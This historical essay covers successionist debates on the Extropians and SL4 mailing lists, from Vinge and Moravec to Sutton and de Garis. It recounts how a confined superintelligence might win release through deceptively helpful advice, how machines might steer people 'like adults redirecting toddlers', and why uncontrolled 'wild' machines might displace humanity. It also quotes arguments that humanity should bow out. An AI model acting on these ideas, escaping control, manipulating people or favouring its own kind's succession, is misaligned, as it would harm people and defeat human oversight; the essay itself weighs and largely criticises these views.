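# Should superhuman AI replace humanity? The debate on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists

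## The two mailing lists and what "replacing humanity" meant on them

Extropians and SL4 were two e-mail discussion lists on which transhumanists argued about the future of intelligence from the 1990s into the early 2000s. Most writers on both lists took for granted the transhumanist view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human biological limits. They disagreed about what should happen if technology produced minds far beyond human ones, and in particular about whether it would be acceptable, or even good, for such minds to replace humanity. The view that it would be is now called successionism, a term that is newer than the debate and covers positions that differ a good deal.

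### The Extropians list and SL4

The Extropians list belonged to the Extropy Institute, a non-profit dating from 1988. According to the institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, which is undated but has references as late as 2003, T. O. Morrow coined the word "extropy" in 1988. It plays on "entropy" and stands loosely for intelligence, vitality, diversity and growth. The Observer (1995), a British newspaper, described the Extropians in a cover story as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, most of them American. Their prime mover was Max More, a 30-year-old from Bristol who became the institute's president.

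The list had run since 1991, according to the welcome message quoted by More (2000) in *What is appropriate to the Extropians email list*. Greg Burch, a lawyer and a director of the institute, recalled its history in August 1998 in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* (Burch, 1998). The list was small at first. Only institute members and other paying subscribers could take part, and most of them knew each other off the list. Around the middle of 1995 the institute dropped the fee, and strangers joined. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)* (Wilson, 1994) reports that 21 people posted 24 messages during one quiet spell in the paying years. The archive folder for August 2000, *Extropians By Subject*, holds 1,633 messages.

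Several people who wrote there later became well known. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats Wikipedia's list of notable members, which includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange. It also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught writer on AI who later started SL4.

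Before SL4, Yudkowsky had already started another offshoot of the Extropians list. In April 1999 he announced a restricted list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about superhuman intelligence as fast as possible. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list the new list's "original parent" and complained that it talked too little about what to do now. His charter ruled out several subjects, including whether a future is desirable in principle. He granted that such questions were "entirely legitimate" and sent them back to Extropians. So for a time, the keenest builders had agreed not to discuss among themselves whether machines ought to replace people.

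SL4 is short for "shock level 4". *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former subscriber's memoir, explains the name. Yudkowsky had argued on Extropians that most people cannot think coherently about a technology too many "shock levels" above what they already know. He started SL4 so that people could discuss the most shocking ideas, those of level 4, without stopping to explain less shocking ones. The largest level 4 idea was artificial general intelligence. SL4 was running by February 2002, when Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, invited Extropians to its first live chat. He warned them that SL4 was a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, and that moderators might step in.

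The two lists stayed close. The Extropy Institute lent its server for that first chat. According to a later explanation on SL4's chat page, both organisations' chat rooms ran on one machine, and there was "considerable overlap" between the people in the two organisations. They had no formal tie, but an argument begun on one list could easily continue on the other, with the same people.

### The Singularity and the words around it

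Much of the vocabulary of both lists came from a short essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, wrote it for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030.

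Vinge argued that invention would speed up once minds greater than human ones were doing it, and that these minds could invent still greater ones. He took this last step from the statistician I. J. Good, who had reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow. On the lists, a seed AI was an AI built to start this explosion by repeatedly improving its own design, and a superintelligence was the mind that would eventually result. Bostrom's *What is Transhumanism?* (1998) defined superintelligence as artificial intelligence that outclasses the best human brains in practically every discipline, including practical wisdom and social skills.

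Vinge called the event the Singularity, the point at which existing models of the future stop working. Some readers doubted that the future would be so unpredictable. In a discussion of Vinge's idea on the Extropians list in 1998, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) granted that people might be like ants compared with the minds that would exist after the Singularity. But ants can predict some of what humans do, and Finney thought that general principles of selection and evolution, of the kind Hanson had been applying, might let people predict some of what those minds would do. This matters for the replacement debate because nobody can call a successor good or bad while holding that nothing can be known about it.

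Vinge was gloomier about humanity's prospects than his reputation as a prophet of technology suggests. "The physical extinction of the human race is one possibility," he wrote, and he did not think it the most frightening one. He also imagined minds of roughly human ability serving as components in larger systems, with some of these minds so one-sided that his contemporaries would have put them in a mental hospital. Good's hopes had depended on a machine docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge thought this naive, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He expected confinement to fail and strict built-in rules to produce a weaker machine that would lose out to unrestricted rivals. He thought laws against the research would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

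In his best case, humans "would become their own successors" and those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly. One way to get there was the gradual joining of people and computers, which he called intelligence amplification. Another, much discussed on the lists, was uploading. Bostrom described it as scanning the connections in a human brain and simulating them on a computer, so that the person could move from a body to a digital existence. A mind that has made this move is called an upload.

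### The human form as a stage

More (1996) posted *The Extropian Principles*, his statement of the Extropian outlook, to the list on 25 July 1996, remarking that many newer subscribers might never have read it. The five headings in this version are Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Spontaneous Order means preferring markets and voluntary arrangements to central control. All five principles rest on an account of evolution in which mindless matter gave rise to instinct, instinct to learning, and learning to conceptual thought, which quickened the pace. More wrote that Extropians wanted to sustain and speed up this process until it carried them "into posthumanity".

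A posthuman is a being whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. On the lists, the word could describe a being that began as a machine, but More meant the "persons" that Extropians would turn themselves into. They would have unprecedented capacity, be potentially immortal and be able to reprogram themselves. He expected people to evolve alongside their intelligent machines and eventually merge with them.

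The institute's FAQ explicitly distinguishes More's transhumanism from that of the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word in the 1950s. Huxley thought man would remain man while transcending himself, whereas More's transhumanism takes the change all the way from human to posthuman. It treats the present human form as a stage that people pass through, with no special reason to stop there. According to the FAQ, posthumans could do more good than people can, and also more harm, much as people can do more of both than apes or monkeys.

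### Three ways to be succeeded

"Replacing humanity" could mean at least three things in these discussions, and much of the disagreement came from people defending one meaning against critics of another.

People may choose to become posthuman. Burch (1998) described how in *Re: FAQ: Practicalities and the Transhumanist Program*, a post of 16 August 1998 answering questions that Bostrom had drafted for a transhumanist FAQ. Burch suggested that a person starts with a wearable computer and later has a display fitted to the retina. Gene therapy gradually becomes genetic enhancement. Next comes a direct link between nerves and computer, and eventually the person becomes an upload. Nobody dies at any point, and people who dislike the idea can go slowly. If everybody did this, no biological humans would be left.

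People may also die out naturally while machines carry on. Birth rates could stay below replacement everywhere, without anyone using force, while machines run the farms and hospitals until the last person dies of old age. The machines would then continue with science and the settlement of space. The institute's FAQ cited United Nations projections that 39 countries would have smaller populations by 2050, with Japan and Germany down by 14 per cent. It cited them to calm fears about overpopulation and did not consider whether the decline could end in extinction.

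Replacement may also mean that machines kill people or push them aside. In Vinge's argument about confinement, a machine's builders lock it away with little access to the outside world. It thinks a million times faster than they do, and over what are years of its own time it works out advice that seems helpful but also sets it free. If it then used the Earth's matter and energy for something else, people would die. Machines could also displace people through the economy. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher jobs until only a small fraction of humanity did truly productive work. If that trend went a little further, people could no longer pay for land or power in an economy of machines.

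Burch's sequence makes the line between becoming a machine and being killed by one look firmer than it is. Bostrom noted that uploading lets a person migrate only "given certain philosophical assumptions" about consciousness and personal identity. If those assumptions are false, the upload is a copy, the original is dead, and in a world of uploads machines have replaced everyone, with everyone's consent. The roboticist Hans Moravec had proposed a procedure to meet this worry in *Mind Children*, a book More had put among his ten leading recommendations. Fehlinger (1999), a reader who had come across the list in 1997, recalled in *Remembrance of things transhuman (rest)* that the most striking thing in the book was this procedure, in which a mind moves to a machine gradually, with no duplicate and no break in consciousness. Vinge raised a difficulty that no procedure removes. A mind that lives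 indefinitely must keep growing, and it may eventually have little fellow-feeling left for the person it once was.

More's Principles clearly support voluntary transformation. He rejected coercion even for the "good of the whole", and he wanted individuals to use their own judgment in weighing the risks of changing themselves. Bostrom also spoke of making posthumanity possible for "those who so want".

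The other two outcomes are harder to judge by Extropian principles. The ban on coercion counts against killing, but it binds only those who have adopted it, and a machine may not have. It also doesn't settle whether an Extropian may build a machine that will probably ignore it. Max More favoured "careful and cautious development" of powerful technologies and in the same sentence refused to "stifle evolutionary advancement", without explaining which should take priority when they conflict. The ban doesn't apply if humanity dies out peacefully, because nobody is coerced. Extropians had another reason to dislike that future, since they regarded ageing and death as problems to solve, but opposing involuntary death gives no reason to object if people decline treatment and have no children.

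The deeper uncertainty is what the Extropians were trying to increase. In 1996 Max More defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. The definition does not mention human beings, and a civilisation of machines could have more of every item. A reader who took extropy itself as the goal could conclude that the end of the human species was no great loss, or even a gain. A reader who gave more weight to his constant "we" would conclude that the programme was for the benefit of the people carrying it out. The text permits both readings, although the second fits more of its sentences. The institute's later wording also favours the second, since the FAQ treats extropy as only a metaphor for whatever contributes to "our flourishing". In a 2001 postscript, Bostrom more bluntly asked transhumanists to strive for "technology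 for humanity" rather than technology that would replace it.

### What the archives can show

There is no count of how many list members favoured replacement. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* puts the surviving Extropians archive at about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. That averages 65 messages each, but, as is common on mailing lists, a few people wrote a great deal and most wrote little or nothing. Even in the quiet spell of 1994, 18 per cent of the text came from one address. Replacement was also only one of many topics. The subject lines of August 2000 include oil reserves, soy, gun laws and copyright, as well as Moravec's interview by the BBC.

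The list's rules narrowed the range of opinion too. A notice posted in April 1997, *Meta: Remember The Faqs*, told subscribers that the list was not for debating the basics, and that anyone arguing for a natural death at sixty could expect refutation and then silence. A year later, *META: Extropians list to become two lists* (More 1998) announced a plan for one list for members and another open even to "anti-Extropian" writers. People who found the enterprise repellent had little reason to join either list, so the opponents of replacement in the archive are mostly transhumanists themselves.

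The public archive of the Extropians list is missing whole years. It starts in July 1996, five years after the list began, and the early subscribers had agreed to keep their discussions private. Technical trouble later brought the list down, and the archive of the institute's new list, Extropy-Chat, begins about a year and a half after a widely used copy of the old archive stops. Some dates are also wrong, such as the February 2036 end date on the folder for August 2000. Writers answered each other by pasting in earlier messages, so one person's words often appear inside another's post. Burch's post on how to become posthuman names Bostrom once, at the top, and after that only an angle bracket at the start of a line separates Bostrom's questions from Burch's answers.

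## Machines as humanity's children: Moravec's case and its defenders

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, made the best-known case for letting machines succeed humanity. He came to the subject through practical work. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile in Wired magazine, reports that Moravec spent most of the 1970s trying to teach a robot to cross a room, and that in 1979 he had one that reached its destination three times out of four and took five hours to travel 90 feet. He set out his argument in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and in articles and talks from the years between, which share many paragraphs.

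### From genes to culture to machines

Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, treated the history of life as a history of information. Each human body follows about a billion bits of instructions in DNA, by his count, and natural selection took some three billion years to assemble them. Selection eventually produced nervous systems that learn. He argued that learning is a faster kind of evolution because an animal can try something new without growing a new body. Animals then began to pass on what they had learned, by example and later through language, and people added printing and computers. With modern technology, people were rediscovering in years what biological evolution had taken millions of years to produce.

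In Moravec's account, culture has become a second inheritance alongside the genes and is outgrowing them. He called this change a "genetic takeover", a phrase from a 1982 book by A. G. Cairns-Smith. According to *Memetic Takeover*, Cairns-Smith held that the planet had already been through several such takeovers. Culture still needs people to keep it going, but machines do more of that work every year. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, and so pass culture directly from one generation of machines to the next (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec*).

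In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his own synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec also argued that nobody was likely to stop robots from advancing, because each improvement tends to benefit the people who invent, make and use them, so somebody always has a reason to take the next step. He expected robots that perform better than people to take over essential work, and wrote that they "could displace us from existence". This prospect alarmed him less than it did others, because he regarded the machines as our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". He concluded that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

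Only that conclusion is about what people ought to do. Someone could accept every forecast before it and still think the outcome a catastrophe, because winning a competition doesn't make the winner worth serving. Moravec needs a further premise, that what matters in humanity is mainly the information it passes on, whatever carries it. His reason for believing this was that a person's genes usually survive in children and relatives, but much of what the person has learned dies with the body. That is a good argument for preserving more of people's minds but a much weaker one for doing without the people, since few would say that a library's readers had survived if the library outlasted everyone able to read it.

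Moravec found it disappointing to think of being merely an ancestor, "grandly upstaged" by artificial progeny. He thought genetic engineering would not help much, because a superhuman made of protein would be a second-rate robot that only "human chauvinists" would prefer. He proposed instead the gradual upload that had so struck Fehlinger. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to let the program stand in for that layer, and checks that nothing feels different. The surgeon then removes the tissue and repeats the process on deeper layers until the skull is empty. Afterwards the patient can think a thousand times faster, make copies of himself and merge his memories with other people's. Moravec expected merging to be so useful that "in the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences",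 which means that even people who joined the machines would not last long as individuals.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) described the outcome in two ways, depending on the reader's point of view. Humanity will have produced "a worthy successor", a phrase a symposium took up in 2025, or it will have transformed itself into something new. These are very different events for anyone alive at the time who has not uploaded.

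### Four generations of robots

Moravec based his timetable on the retina, which he considered the best understood large part of the human nervous system. It sends the brain about a million results ten times a second. Computer-vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so the retina does the equivalent of a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. As a compromise, Moravec multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000 and estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion instructions a second, or 10 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. If that continued, he wrote in 1989, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

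*Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) divided the path to that inheritance into four generations of "universal robots", machines that could do many jobs depending on the program they ran.

| Generation | Years | Processing power | Compared with | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Reptiles | Moves around, finds and handles ordinary objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Mammals | Learns from success and failure |
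| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS | Primates | Simulates the world and rehearses its actions |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 MIPS | Humans | Reasons |

The 1993 version gives the fourth generation only 3,000,000 MIPS. That is below Moravec's own estimate for the human brain, so he probably intended the later figure.

Suppose a robot can't finish a job because part of the kitchen is too cramped. A first-generation robot stays stuck until somebody changes the kitchen or the software. A second-generation robot makes several false starts but usually finds a way to finish. A third-generation robot has a simulator, so it can make its mistakes in simulation and probably succeed at the first real attempt. If someone tells a fourth-generation robot that water is running in the bathtub, it works out that the tub will overflow and goes to turn off the tap. It would also accept instructions as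 general as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot".

Moravec had already changed his predicted dates several times. He told Platt that in the 1970s he had expected machines to equal humans by the mid-1980s. Around 1978 he recalculated and added twenty years. By 1995 he was predicting that robots would do every job at least as well as people by around 2040. A few years later, *Rise of the Robots* predicted that robots would start rivalling human intelligence by 2050 and put the computing power they would need at 100 trillion instructions a second, ten times his earlier figure.

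Moravec was right about the hardware, but the robots he expected did not follow. When he wrote *Rise of the Robots*, high-end desktop computers had recently reached the 1,000 MIPS that his first generation of robots required, and ordinary desktop processors passed 30,000 MIPS before 2010. The household robot that people bought in large numbers in the 2000s was a single-purpose vacuum cleaner, and robots meant for general housework were only beginning to reach the market in the mid-2020s.

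AI also advanced by a route that Moravec had thought less promising. In 1989 he thought neural networks were best at simple learning of the kind seen in slugs, and he expected robotics to make the fastest progress on the hardest problems. The language models of the 2020s are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, and they could write essays and solve mathematical problems well before any robot could be trusted alone in an unfamiliar kitchen. That order fits his observation that reasoning is easier to mechanise than seeing and moving. His prediction that machines would inherit human culture has held up better than his timetable, because a program trained on human writing takes in that culture more directly than a robot that learns by physical trial and error. Such a program may not hold the human values it has read about, however.

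### A pension for the human race, and the Exes

Moravec expected robots first to take people's jobs and then to support them. Once robots ran farming and manufacturing, he argued, most people could earn money only by serving one another. They would spend it on food and goods from industries that employed nobody and bought no entertainment, so the money wouldn't come back to them. In the "ridiculous extreme", he wrote, robots would fill warehouses with essentials that no human could afford. His solution was to tax the robot companies and pay out the proceeds as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. He called this the "long, comfortable retirement" of the original human race, and said the citizens of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia already lived on something similar.

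Human voters would have to keep the companies obedient. Robots would not get the vote, and Moravec had few qualms about keeping them in "disenfranchised bondage", because a robot, unlike a human slave, can be built to enjoy the role. Voters would write human rights and anti-trust law into the companies' software, along with clauses requiring law-abiding companies to suppress any that went wrong. To compete for customers, the companies would study human psychology in ever greater detail, and by about 2050 they would be steering people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers".

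People on Earth could improve their health, strength and intelligence within broadly human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to leave Earth and give up human legal standing, police protection, the pension and the vote. They would receive a severance payment large enough to start a homestead in space. Moravec called such people "Exes", for ex-humans. He also used the word for ex-companies, the research divisions of robot firms in space that were left on their own when the parent firm failed.

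In Moravec's account, Exes would continually redesign themselves, trade inventions, merge and sometimes fight. He compared them to the life in pond water under a microscope, but with creatures up to the size of planets. An Ex that failed to keep up was "likely to be eaten", and another would use its materials and useful thoughts for its own purposes. This might also be what usually happened to people who waited too long to leave Earth. A few might get past the dangers of the solar system, as some hatchling turtles reach the sea despite the birds hunting them.

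The pension would not be permanent either. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Moravec (1995) described Exes converting the matter around them into computing machinery and spreading outward at nearly the speed of light. Earth "can hardly escape the transformation", and the robots guarding it would be helpless to stop it. Its inhabitants might continue as simulations in the minds that had absorbed them, without noticing any change. In the synopsis of *Robot*, he wrote that the obedient, "tame" machines could protect people "for a while", but that the future belonged to the "wild" ones beyond human control. "Bowing out" therefore covers both a retirement that people would vote for and a later transformation that nobody would ask them about.

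### Whether the heirs would share our values

Machines can be humanity's heirs only if they carry something of ours forward. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) wrote that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values", and he treated this as part of what makes them children of our minds. But his account of how the machines work gives more reason to doubt this claim than to believe it.

*The Age of Robots* describes companies on Earth whose powerful reasoning modules make the plans, while much simpler modules, written by humans, determine which outcomes are desirable. The same reasoning power could therefore serve almost any goal, and the machines behave well because people have chosen the goals and keep enforcing them. That enforcement ends in space. Moravec acknowledged that the built-in laws would lose significance there as the machines altered themselves without direction from human voters,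 and that ex-humans would have no mandatory laws from the start.

He still gave two reasons for expecting decency. The first was that ex-humans would probably stay decent, since "why choose to become a psychopath?" This is a rhetorical question, and it applies only to Exes who were once human. The second was that in a society of immortals with perfect memories, trustworthy beings would find more partners than cheats would. This has some force among beings that need each other's cooperation, but it offers little protection to people on Earth, who by then would have nothing an Ex wanted except the planet. It also does not save the slow emigrants in the same article.

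Moravec also thought that Exes would keep their deepest principles in "constitutions" that they rarely changed. He expected these constitutions to evolve, with effective ones spreading and ineffective ones dying out. Human kindness might last through this process if it helped constitutions survive and spread, but it would have no advantage simply for being human.

*Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, an internet post whose writer said the question had troubled him for six years, raises a similar doubt for different reasons. It argues that mind children would not think or feel as humans do, if only because they would face different problems of survival. The new designs might also be unstable, so people could entrust their minds to machines that soon died out for unforeseen reasons. Moravec had no real answer to this. If the machines might fail, stepping aside early could lose everything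 he hoped to preserve.

### Platt's interview and Weizenbaum's objection

Platt went to Pittsburgh to find out why Moravec was so cheerful about machines replacing humanity. Moravec was shy and good-humoured, and didn't drive because so much moving mass made him uneasy. He told Platt that once machines in space outgrew those on Earth, "I don't think humanity will last long", though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He did not regard this as a loss, asking "Do we really want more of what we have now?" and wondering who would want further millennia of "the same old human soap opera".

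Others were appalled. Joseph Weizenbaum, an emeritus professor of computer science at MIT, complained, in Platt's paraphrase, that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose had used the word "horrific" twice in a long essay that discussed Moravec's ideas. Platt gave no reasons for Weizenbaum's comparison, and Moravec did not answer it by name. The comparison is unfair as a description of Moravec's intentions, since he proposed a pension for everyone and did not propose harming anyone. If Weizenbaum meant that it is dangerous to tell living people that their part in history is over, the objection is serious even if Moravec's intentions were good.

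When Platt said that the machines would bring about our demise, Moravec replied, "But I don't consider it a demise." He argued that robots would be a continuation of humanity and would no more mean its extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them. He added that robots would be more likely than biological children to resurrect us, because they could reconstruct the past by tracing atomic events backwards. He also argued that an asteroid, an unstable sun or an incurable disease would sooner or later threaten everyone on Earth, and that beings that had changed themselves radically would be more likely to survive.

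Platt suggested that companies programmed to compete would look for loopholes in the laws meant to control them, and that a second set of rules to catch the rule-breakers would have the same weakness. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and he called writing these laws the most important thing humanity would ever do. When Platt asked about people who did not want this kind of progress, Moravec said they would get used to it. He argued that nobody would force it on them, since each person could decide whether to buy a housecleaning robot, and later whether to buy a better one.

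That last answer is the weakest in the interview. Someone who chooses to buy a robot cleaner is not choosing to fill the asteroid belt with superintelligent wildlife, and someone who never buys one meets the same end. Minutes earlier, Moravec had compared people like himself to "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", which implies that customers can't change the outcome either. If they can, then so could Moravec, and he had to defend the outcome on its merits.

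### Minsky's version

Marvin Minsky arrived at the same image by considering the problem of ageing. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, an essay for Scientific American, Minsky (1994) argued that medicine had raised the average lifespan but not the maximum, which had stayed near 115 years. He also argued that brains had limits, citing experiments reviewed by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research in which people never stored more than about two bits a second for long. At that rate, someone who studied for twelve hours a day for a century would learn about three billion bits, less than a compact disc then held. He concluded that people who wanted longer lives and better minds would replace their body parts, and eventually their brains, with artificial ones.

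Marvin Minsky's 1994 article "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" answered its title question, "Yes, but they will be our children." Minsky expected people to eventually replace every part of their bodies and brains, and wrote that "in doing so, we'll be making ourselves into machines." He saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace us, because there would be no separate "us" and "them".

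Minsky's version is easier to accept than Moravec's because, for most of the essay, the person who grows old is supposed to remain the same person after getting a new brain. But the essay moves between this idea and the idea of having children, who are not the same people as their parents, without marking the change. Minsky also wrote of designing "mind-children" to think a million times faster than we do, so that half a minute would seem to them as long as a year. These would be new beings, and someone who never got a replacement brain would not live on as one of them.

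Minsky saw that designing these children raised questions that ordinary parents don't face, such as what mind-children should know, how many there should be, and "who should decide their attributes". He thought that no popular system of ethics was ready to answer them. Moravec had assumed that the children would turn out broadly like us, but Minsky treated this as something people would have to decide. He didn't say who should decide it or how. He also wasn't confident of public support. In informal polls at his talks, at least three quarters of the audience seemed to think that human lives were already too long.

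### The exchange on the Extropians list in January 2001

By 2001 Moravec's image of machines as humanity's children was familiar on the Extropians list. On 16 January Fehlinger remarked that some subscribers could calmly contemplate events that would horrify most outsiders. Finney replied the same day with a short defence of the mind-children idea. He did not much care whether our descendants were "meat or metal". He argued that everyone already expects to die and leave the world to their children, and that most people find comfort in this. He asked why it should be horrifying to die and leave the world to our machines instead. He wrote that "we must love our bodies and hate our minds" if we honour the offspring of one and fear the offspring of the other.

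He attributed the difference in feeling to instinct and custom, which lead people to find a baby sweet and a robot soulless. He thought people could set these reactions aside for a moment and notice how alike the two cases are. He also thought most people had rejected the idea only because they had never heard the argument for it.

Finney does show that the objection can't rest only on what a descendant is made of. If a robot grew up in a family and was kind, funny and fond of its parents, it would be hard to say why its metal body should disqualify it. But he compares the death of one generation, which the next survives, with the end of all human generations. A woman who dies at ninety usually expects her grandchildren to go on living. In the world he describes, the grandchildren would also be gone, or would never have been born. His argument also relies on people's acceptance of death,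 which the list's members were trying to abolish.

Charlie Stross, a science-fiction writer on the list, took a more moderate line that day. He observed that new technologies seldom destroy old ones. Film shrank theatre without killing it, and television did the same to film. He said he would be "somewhat surprised and offended" if anyone argued that the human species was required to get out of the way of progress. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because theatres survive as long as people want to go to them, and humans would need to be similarly in demand in an economy run by machines.

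Fehlinger answered Finney that evening by pointing to Moravec himself, who "paints some pretty scary pictures". Recalling *Robot* from memory, he described people who resign from the human race, take a severance package and go into space, where the earliest Exes pick off the newcomers and might eventually hold Earth hostage. He wanted to show why ordinary people found the prospect chilling, and he doubted that anyone could, or should, make it sound more appealing to them. He did not mean to attack anyone's position.

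Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, didn't recognise this description. On 17 January she asked where Moravec had said that Exes would lie in wait for people leaving Earth. She saw no reason for them to waste energy squabbling there, since space is vast and new minds would be valuable. Fehlinger could not give the passage because he had lent out his copy. He now thought Moravec had described the Exes eating the newcomers or putting them to work, rather than blasting them.

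Moravec's earlier texts largely support Fehlinger. *The Age of Robots* includes the pond water, the severance payment, the eating of latecomers and the suggestion that Earth would need a planetary defence. Fehlinger had even mentioned birds swooping on newly hatched turtles, which he remembered from a film, apparently without realising that Moravec had used the same image for Exes. Atkins had a point as well, since Moravec expected Exes to settle most of their conflicts by compromise or merger. He told Platt that war between robots would be rare because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". That gives strong machines a reason not to fight each other, but no reason to spare a weak newcomer who can't fight back.

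### How far a machine is like a child

Parents shape their children, but a baby is born with human fears, attachments and pleasures, most of which no one had to plan. The builders of a machine have much more control, but whatever they fail to build in or train in may be missing. Moravec describes robot servants that are content to serve. If a designer can make a mind enjoy servitude, its likes and dislikes come from the design and need not be human, even if we call the machine a child.

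Couples can also decide not to have a child, and they make that decision only for their own family. If a few companies build a successor to humanity, they make everyone a parent, including people who would have refused. Moravec dealt with this by calling the machines inevitable, but people don't usually call it parenthood when nobody could have prevented the birth.

Above all, children do not normally displace living parents. They grow up beside them for decades and inherit when the parents die of other causes. Minsky's essay describes a Mediterranean octopus that stops eating after it spawns and starves, perhaps because evolution favours offspring that needn't compete with their parents. Humans and elephants, by contrast, live long after their young are born, and Minsky thought this was because the young have so much to learn from their elders. So the old generation stays in the species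 that depend most on culture. Moravec based his case on culture, but the fate he proposed for humanity is closer to the octopus's.

He could reply that the old stay only while they have something to teach, and that people will eventually have nothing to teach a superintelligence. That may well be true, but adults do not ask their parents to die when the parents stop being useful, and Moravec himself hoped that tame machines would look after us as some children look after elderly parents. The comparison with children supports caring about the machines if they turn out to have minds and treating an artificial descendant as a possible member of the family, but not replacing people who are still alive or the human children they might have had.

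### Sutton and Page

The most prominent scientist to defend succession in similar terms today is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he argued that people should prepare for succession instead of resisting it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity and could enforce a halt, that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. He said people could choose to see the machines as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Moravec had presented the kinship as a fact, but if it is a choice of attitude, it can't be the reason the outcome is good.

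Google founder Larry Page's similar view is known mainly from other people's accounts of an argument he had with Elon Musk. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the argument at a party in Napa Valley, described it in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page maintained that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution and would almost certainly turn out well if people left it free. Musk asked how he could be sure that it would not destroy everything people care about, and Page accused him of being "speciesist", of treating some beings as inferior just because they were made of silicon. The New York Times dated the party to July 2015, while Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the quarrel in 2013. Tegmark is the best witness because he was a bystander, while Musk has an interest in the story. However, Musk had given money to the institute Tegmark helped found.

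## De Garis and the war over artilects

Moravec hoped that people would welcome their successors as children. Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, also wanted people to build these successors, but warned that they might exterminate humanity. He expected people to fight over whether to build them, in a war that would kill billions.

### A builder of artificial brains

De Garis studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics in Australia, then worked in computing in Europe before taking up AI at 40. In 1992 he moved to Japan, where he came to lead the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a research institute in Kyoto prefecture. His field was evolvable hardware, in which a computer designs circuits by a process modelled on natural selection. It generates many designs and tests each one on a chip that software can rewire. It then keeps the designs that do a task best, combines and alters them,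 and tests the results. After enough rounds, a circuit may work well even though nobody can explain how it works.

His main instrument was the CAM-Brain Machine, of which four existed. Broderick (2002), in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, passed on de Garis's description of it to the Extropians list. According to de Garis, the machine could evolve a circuit of 1,000 artificial neurons in a few seconds and run 64,000 such circuits together. De Garis and Korkin (2001), in *An artificial brain*, described using the technology to build a 75-million-neuron brain for a robot kitten. De Garis put the human brain at about 100 billion neurons, so the kitten would have had less than a thousandth as many.

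List members therefore knew him as someone who built things. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who often wrote to the list, called his work "very nice research with a high gosh-factor" in January 2001. E. Shaun Russell, who had talked with him at a party, wrote on 13 May 2000 that the robot cat seemed to be on schedule. Finney (1997) was less impressed. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, he summarised a Wired interview about a planned million-neuron brain and remarked that de Garis seemed to have "a ways to go before his machines take over".

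### From atoms to artilects

De Garis called a machine of godlike intelligence an artilect, short for "artificial intellect". He set out most of his argument in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990) and expanded it in *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a draft of the book he published in 2005. A 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, gives the figures.

De Garis estimated that the brain processes up to 10¹⁶ bits a second by multiplying its roughly 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections per neuron and up to 10 bits a second per connection. He then extended Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every year or two, and expected a single atom to store one bit by about 2020. He calculated that an object the size of an apple, with about 10²⁴ atoms each switching in a quadrillionth of a second, could process roughly 10⁴⁰ bits a second, a trillion trillion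 times the brain's rate. (His own factors give 10³⁹.) Ordinary computing at this density would produce enough heat to make the machine explode, so he relied on "reversible" computing, which keeps all its information and in principle need not give off heat. Without the heat, a machine could be as big as an asteroid and process 10⁵² bits a second.

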